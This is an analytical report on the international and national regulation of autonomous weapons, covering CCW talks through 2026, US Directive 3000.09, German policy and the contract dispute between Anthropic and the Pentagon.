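Arms treaties can work without strict verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on states' own reports, with fact-finding missions as a fallback. Human Rights Watch (2022) expects a treaty on autonomous weapons to work partly through stigma, which it says would help stem arms races and avoid proliferation. But stigma depends on someone noticing the violation, which is harder with autonomous weapons than with landmines. A mine in a field is evidence that somebody laid it, but a drone that selected its own target leaves the same wreckage as one flown by a pilot.

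States may also fear that an enemy who ignores the ban will defeat them. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that battles would become too fast for human approval and that enemies would attack the radio links that approval depends on. He thought that once one country had weapons that didn't need approval, every other country would have a powerful incentive to acquire them.

Jamming in Ukraine has confirmed that radio links are vulnerable, but a ban on autonomous target selection would weaken an army less than this suggests. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't include software that locks onto a target a person has chosen. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of an army's 100 drones, 45 of them after the operator has marked a target. Target lock lets those 45 continue, so the army would lose only the other 15 because of the ban. It would lose more if the enemy could jam drones farther from their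 targets. It would lose fewer if the ban covered only weapons that target people, because drones could still search for tanks and radars by themselves. The speed of battle matters most for defences against missiles, which the ICRC's proposals would allow.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

States adopted a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded such weapons, and the ICRC considers it one of the most successful disarmament agreements. The ban is a good counterexample to a warning by the French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, quoted by Dumouchel, that any attempt to ban a weapon that doesn't yet exist, on the basis of an unproven risk, is "by definition doomed to failure". One reason early bans are easier, Simpson and Müller suggest, is that people find it less painful to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have.

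But states also gave up little when they agreed to the laser ban. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies can still use lasers against equipment.

Landmines were much harder to ban because armies had relied on them for decades. States first restricted them in 1980, and in 1996 added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays active. Most states decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them completely. The ICRC reports that the number of victims has fallen vastly since then.

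The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it. The ICRC (2025) described "a concerning retreat by some States" from their disarmament commitments. These withdrawals support the argument that states abandon limits on weapons when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never accepted them.

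Autonomous weapons have something in common with both mines and blinding lasers, the two precedents. Those that attack radars and missiles are already in service, and armies would be as reluctant to give them up as they were to give up mines. Drones that use cameras to select people as targets are closer to blinding lasers, because no army openly relies on them, and the ICRC wants a ban while that is still true. But these drones would be useful in almost any infantry battle, and blinding lasers never were. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have also reportedly used a few drones that attack without a person confirming the target.

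The landmine ban is therefore probably the better guide to what a ban on anti-personnel drones would achieve. Some major powers would refuse to join and some members might leave in a crisis, but the ban could still save many lives.

### Armed groups

The ICRC also warns that armed groups, terrorists and criminals might acquire or modify autonomous weapons designed to attack people. It bases this warning on experience with other weapons and cites no case involving autonomous ones. A group has to make or buy each mine, but it can copy the weights of an image-recognition program for almost nothing. It might take them from a captured drone or adapt a civilian program, since weapons and self-driving cars use very similar computer vision, according to *Warfare*. Shops already sell small drones.

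A terrorist group that wants to kill civilians doesn't need an accurate classifier, whereas an army might reject one that mistakes farmers for soldiers. Such groups can already attack with piloted drones, but autonomy would let them launch many at once with few trained pilots and without a radio signal that police could jam or trace.

IHL already binds armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and many of them ignore it, so a new treaty probably wouldn't change their behaviour directly. But it could persuade states and companies not to make anti-personnel drones, which would leave armed groups fewer to steal, buy or copy. The ICRC says that the Arms Trade Treaty already covers trade in autonomous weapons, but customs officers can't stop software files from being sent over the internet. Manufacturers could make captured drones less useful by encrypting the model weights stored on them.

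States would also need defences against groups that had such drones. Those defences might well include guns that shoot down drones automatically, which a ban on weapons that target people would still allow.

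## What rules have states and suppliers adopted?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An officer who launches one has to follow international humanitarian law, government policy and sometimes the software supplier's terms. States came closest to shared rules in September 2026, when they agreed in Geneva on what such rules might contain. In November they failed to agree that the rules should be binding.

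### Talks since 2014

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, first in informal meetings of experts and later in the GGE. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that IHL applies fully to these weapons. In 2023 they asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The GGE's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the group kept revising this "rolling text". The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Decisions required consensus, so any state could block them. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of repeatedly using this rule to prevent treaty negotiations.

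On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, but no state can block a resolution in the Assembly, which decides by vote. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended. General Assembly resolutions don't oblige states to limit their weapons.

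### The elements agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 or shortly afterwards. That evening, In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight and still officially end on its last day. The report contains the "elements", building blocks for a possible agreement. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, in The Straits Times, notes that they are not binding.

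In den Bosch summarised the adopted text a few days later at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, which CCW members hold every five years to take stock. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, he said the text describes which weapons it covers, confirms that IHL and its prohibitions apply, requires human judgement and control, lists ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility and accountability.

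The description of the weapons is wider than in earlier drafts. It refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the new wording means the same as the old. In a network, one drone might spot a vehicle, a distant computer might identify it and a second drone might strike it. These roles could change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

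That breadth could help reviewers catch failures that spread through networks. A review that examined only the second drone would miss a fault in the computer that identified the vehicle. But Sari notes that states might also have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon because it could contribute to an attack. An army that connects every sensor to every launcher would have an almost unlimited number of combinations to review.

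The elements don't cover a system like Lavender, because a person approves each attack, even if an analyst spends only 20 seconds on a name. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of an article from the German technology site heise online, lists the omission of such systems among the gaps in the September text.

The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text restricts systems that can't comply with international humanitarian law. The July draft had prohibited using a weapon whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Such a rule covers changed conditions, since an army that has tested its drones only in summer can't anticipate what they will do in snow. But it doesn't specify how many winter flights would be enough, and a government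 could claim that it already follows the rule.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also dropped all references to design and development. Part of this happened the day before adoption, when In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Without such a provision, the elements concentrate on how armies use a weapon, so a manufacturer could develop one for years before anyone had to object that it could not be used lawfully.

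### Human control and testing

The elements require "control and human judgement" so that attacks comply with the law, and they list measures for exercising them. The United States had asked for flexibility on this point. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye put its own interpretation on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It said that the requirement sets no new legal standard and doesn't demand constant human control in every phase of an attack, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

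On that reading, an officer who chooses the drone's search area, time limit and target profile may have exercised enough control. This would encourage narrower areas and shorter flights, which reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help an operator who has to stop ten drones in 20 seconds. In den Bosch's summary mentions no minimum decision time and no limit on the number of weapons per operator.

The text on testing changed more than any other part. According to ICRC comments on the July draft, it required tests in realistic and varied environments. The functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets had to be adequately predictable and reliable, and the weapon's operation had to be traceable and explainable. On 3 September, In den Bosch tried to save these last four terms by adding explanations of what they meant. According to Human Rights Watch, the next day's final version contained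 none of them.

It did keep a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In den Bosch had already softened this requirement, because nobody can guarantee that a commander understands something, only that he could. It still covers distribution shift to some extent, because an army that doesn't know how its drone reacts to fog or camouflage can hardly claim to understand the drone's effects in those circumstances.

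Dropping reliability weakens the text, because a state that had promised "adequate" reliability would eventually have had to define "adequate". Its engineers could then have worked out how many trials the weapon had to pass. Dropping traceability matters mainly for scraped and poisoned data. A requirement to trace a weapon's operation might have led states to ask where its training pictures came from, and it would have helped investigators reconstruct an attack. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

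The elements on accountability may make commanders more careful, if investigators can later find out what the commanders knew, but they can't make a classifier more accurate. Türkiye's statement also limits their legal effect. The country joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to obligations that a state already has.

According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer of these weapons and the risk that they end up with someone other than the buyer. The revised draft by In den Bosch didn't include this, although it bears directly on the ICRC's concern about armed groups and criminals.

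In den Bosch called the final report "a monumental result". Austria, which wants a treaty, said it was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Both assessments can be right. After arguing for more than ten years, states now had a common description of the weapons and list of topics, but they had reached them by removing the most demanding requirements.

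### The two provisions that the ICRC wanted

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked that it also ban developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Drafts from May and December 2025 had included a restriction like the second, but it was later dropped.

In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements mentions neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to military objects, though these two rules would address particular technical failures more directly than anything in the summary. Under the ban, a weapon would not need to tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, at least when it selects its target. The restriction would exclude the bus that carried soldiers at six and commuters at eight. Neither rule would prevent a drone from mistaking a harvester for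 a tank, so both would still depend on good testing.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to start negotiations on binding rules. By September, 76 states had spoken in favour of negotiations. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 members, or about 55 per cent, but a majority is not enough to start negotiations in the CCW.

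Other counts are higher because they measure something different, such as support for a resolution. A News quotes the ICRC's appeal to the "163 states" that had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee in October. The resolution called for an instrument, but not all of those states insist on a binding one. The heise headline says that 163 states want a ban, which goes further than the ICRC did.

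The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. As a result, the conference never reviewed how well states were following the existing CCW rules on weapons such as incendiaries, mines and blinding lasers.

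In September, Russia's delegate had said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control the weapons. He also called the CCW, where Russia can block a decision, the best place for the talks and said other forums were counterproductive.

Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules. China told the September meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, which is compatible with a treaty or with voluntary guidelines. Human Rights Watch accused India and other states in 2025 of blocking negotiations, but the reports on the November conference don't mention India. Ukraine supported a protocol or was prepared to accept one, according to a Guardian report relayed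 by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Few armies depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine's does, but its government evidently didn't think a protocol would stop it from defending the country.

The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. The GGE now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, and governments will then decide on its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a word that the reports translate as "develop" or "elaborate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate.

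News reports disagree about who was responsible for the outcome. LB.ua blames Russia in its headline, and Russia's tactics were the most disruptive. But Russia's consent alone would not have produced a treaty mandate, because the United States also opposed binding rules and could have blocked the mandate by itself. NPR's conclusion that the weapons "will remain unregulated" for at least two years is too strong, since the conference postponed new international obligations but IHL and national policies still apply.

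Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Even if the GGE recommends a CCW protocol in 2028 and every member agrees, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, and only for states that accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and took almost three years to enter into force. At the same speed, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

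States that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They could agree on stricter rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules wouldn't bind either country.

### The American directive

The United States already has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which was last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what is appropriate, and it neither bans autonomous weapons in general nor requires a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise this judgement before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The drone with its radio off could therefore meet the standard if officials were satisfied with the limits on its flight.

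The directive's requirements correspond fairly well to the ways in which learned and networked weapons fail, but they leave the difficult numbers to officials.

| Possible failure | What the directive requires | What officials still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions or a deceptive enemy | Tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | How many errors are acceptable |
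| A search that continues after the situation has changed | Attacks within the time and area that the commander intended; otherwise the weapon must stop or ask the operator | How large the area and how long the flight may be |
| A faulty software update | New tests after changes to the system | How much testing a new set of weights needs |
| Interference through the network | Protection against tampering and unauthorised access | How much protection is enough |
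| An operator who misunderstands the weapon | Displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear ways to switch functions on and off | How long an operator needs for each decision |
| Training data of unknown origin | Compliance with the department's principles for AI, which call for data sources that people can audit | Whether a commercial model can meet this standard |

The directive is less suited to preventing common-mode failure. It requires weapons to be tested and approved by type, and it sets no limit on how many copies may run on the same model. A thousand identical drones need no more approvals than ten, although a shared fault could do a hundred times as much damage in the larger group.

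Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must be satisfied that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that plans for testing are adequate and that the weapon can be used lawfully. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. If engineers trained the farmland drone to attack lorries as well as armoured vehicles, it would probably need approval again.

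Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous ones that have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, but only if they target objects rather than people. The ICRC makes the same distinction between objects and people, but the directive uses it to decide which weapons need senior review.

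The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable for a ship's gun, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were also defensive. Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested, and specialists within the Army already knew about the Patriot's problems. A review by three very senior officials might not have revealed anything new, but it would have given someone the authority to demand a repair.

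The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, although the weapon still needs a legal review. Urgent need is most likely in a war, when an army meets new terrain and enemy tactics and its old test results are least informative. Waivers would therefore tend to remove the senior review when distribution shift is most dangerous. Outsiders can't judge how often the department grants waivers, because it doesn't publish its decisions.

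### An overdue revision

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Until it does, the 2023 text is the only published standard for checking an American weapon.

The memorandum's two aims are hard to combine, because the data sources of a general-purpose model trained on scraped pictures are difficult to audit. The Pentagon could test such models much more thoroughly, use them only for tasks such as logistics, or relax the standard. Senator Gallego's letter to the defence secretary shows that at least one member of Congress fears it will relax the standard.

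So far Congress has mostly demanded information. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and another passed a year later requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements may help Congress discover a weak review, but they don't prevent an attack. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed a bill that would forbid the Pentagon to kill with autonomous weapons unless a person has authorised it. The bill would change little if launching the drone counts as authorisation, but it would exclude drones that search for targets by themselves if a person has to authorise each target.

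The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. The directive would still require its weapons to go through the same tests and approvals as anyone else's. The command could improve supervision by bringing together people who understand how learned systems fail, but it could also push hard for waivers, since it will presumably be judged by how many autonomous weapons it gets into service.

### Germany's two-part policy

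The American directive starts with a procedure, whereas Germany wants to ban fully autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions, its foreign office told heise online. Germany promotes this approach with France. It is willing to negotiate a binding protocol, but it didn't rule out supporting a different mandate if other states could agree on one. It considers the deadline at the end of 2028 important.

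The German ban may be less strict than it sounds. The farmland drone is not completely beyond human control, because an officer chooses its target profile, search area and launch time. The ban would mainly cover weapons that enlarge their own search area or give themselves new missions, which hardly any army would want. The second part of the policy would cover the mistaken attack on the harvester, but whether it would prevent such an attack depends on the regulations. If they required tests in every season and a limit on the search area, they would address the same failures as the American directive. The main advantage of a treaty would then be that other states had to follow the same rules.

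### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can impose limits too, though they have tended to relax them. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its terms in January 2024. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 but didn't allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

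In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement the day before the deadline. He thought that autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced AI models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

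The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which it said was illegal. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Officials also didn't want to depend on a supplier's consent in an emergency.

Both arguments have some force. Elected governments normally decide how an army fights, and a commander can't consult a lawyer about contract terms in the middle of combat. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no law specifically regulates autonomous weapons and the department can change its own directive. Amodei's point about reliability is consistent with research on learned systems, which often make mistakes with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. A supplier also has a commercial interest in avoiding blame for a disaster, though, and outsiders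 can't easily tell how much this influenced the company's decision.

About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under another law. As of mid-April, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither court had made a final decision, and the appeals court had scheduled a hearing for May.

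OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The terms OpenAI published allow all lawful uses, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each attack, so this clause may permit much of what Anthropic refused. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, the clause could permit more without a change to the contract.

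OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on devices such as drones. This limit is more tangible than a promise about use, because a drone with its radio off can't reach a model on a distant server. But it doesn't cover the small image program in such a drone, which may come from a different supplier. It also doesn't rule out a drone that sends its pictures to a remote computer and receives a target in return. In that case, protection would depend on the contract, the directive and the people who enforce them.
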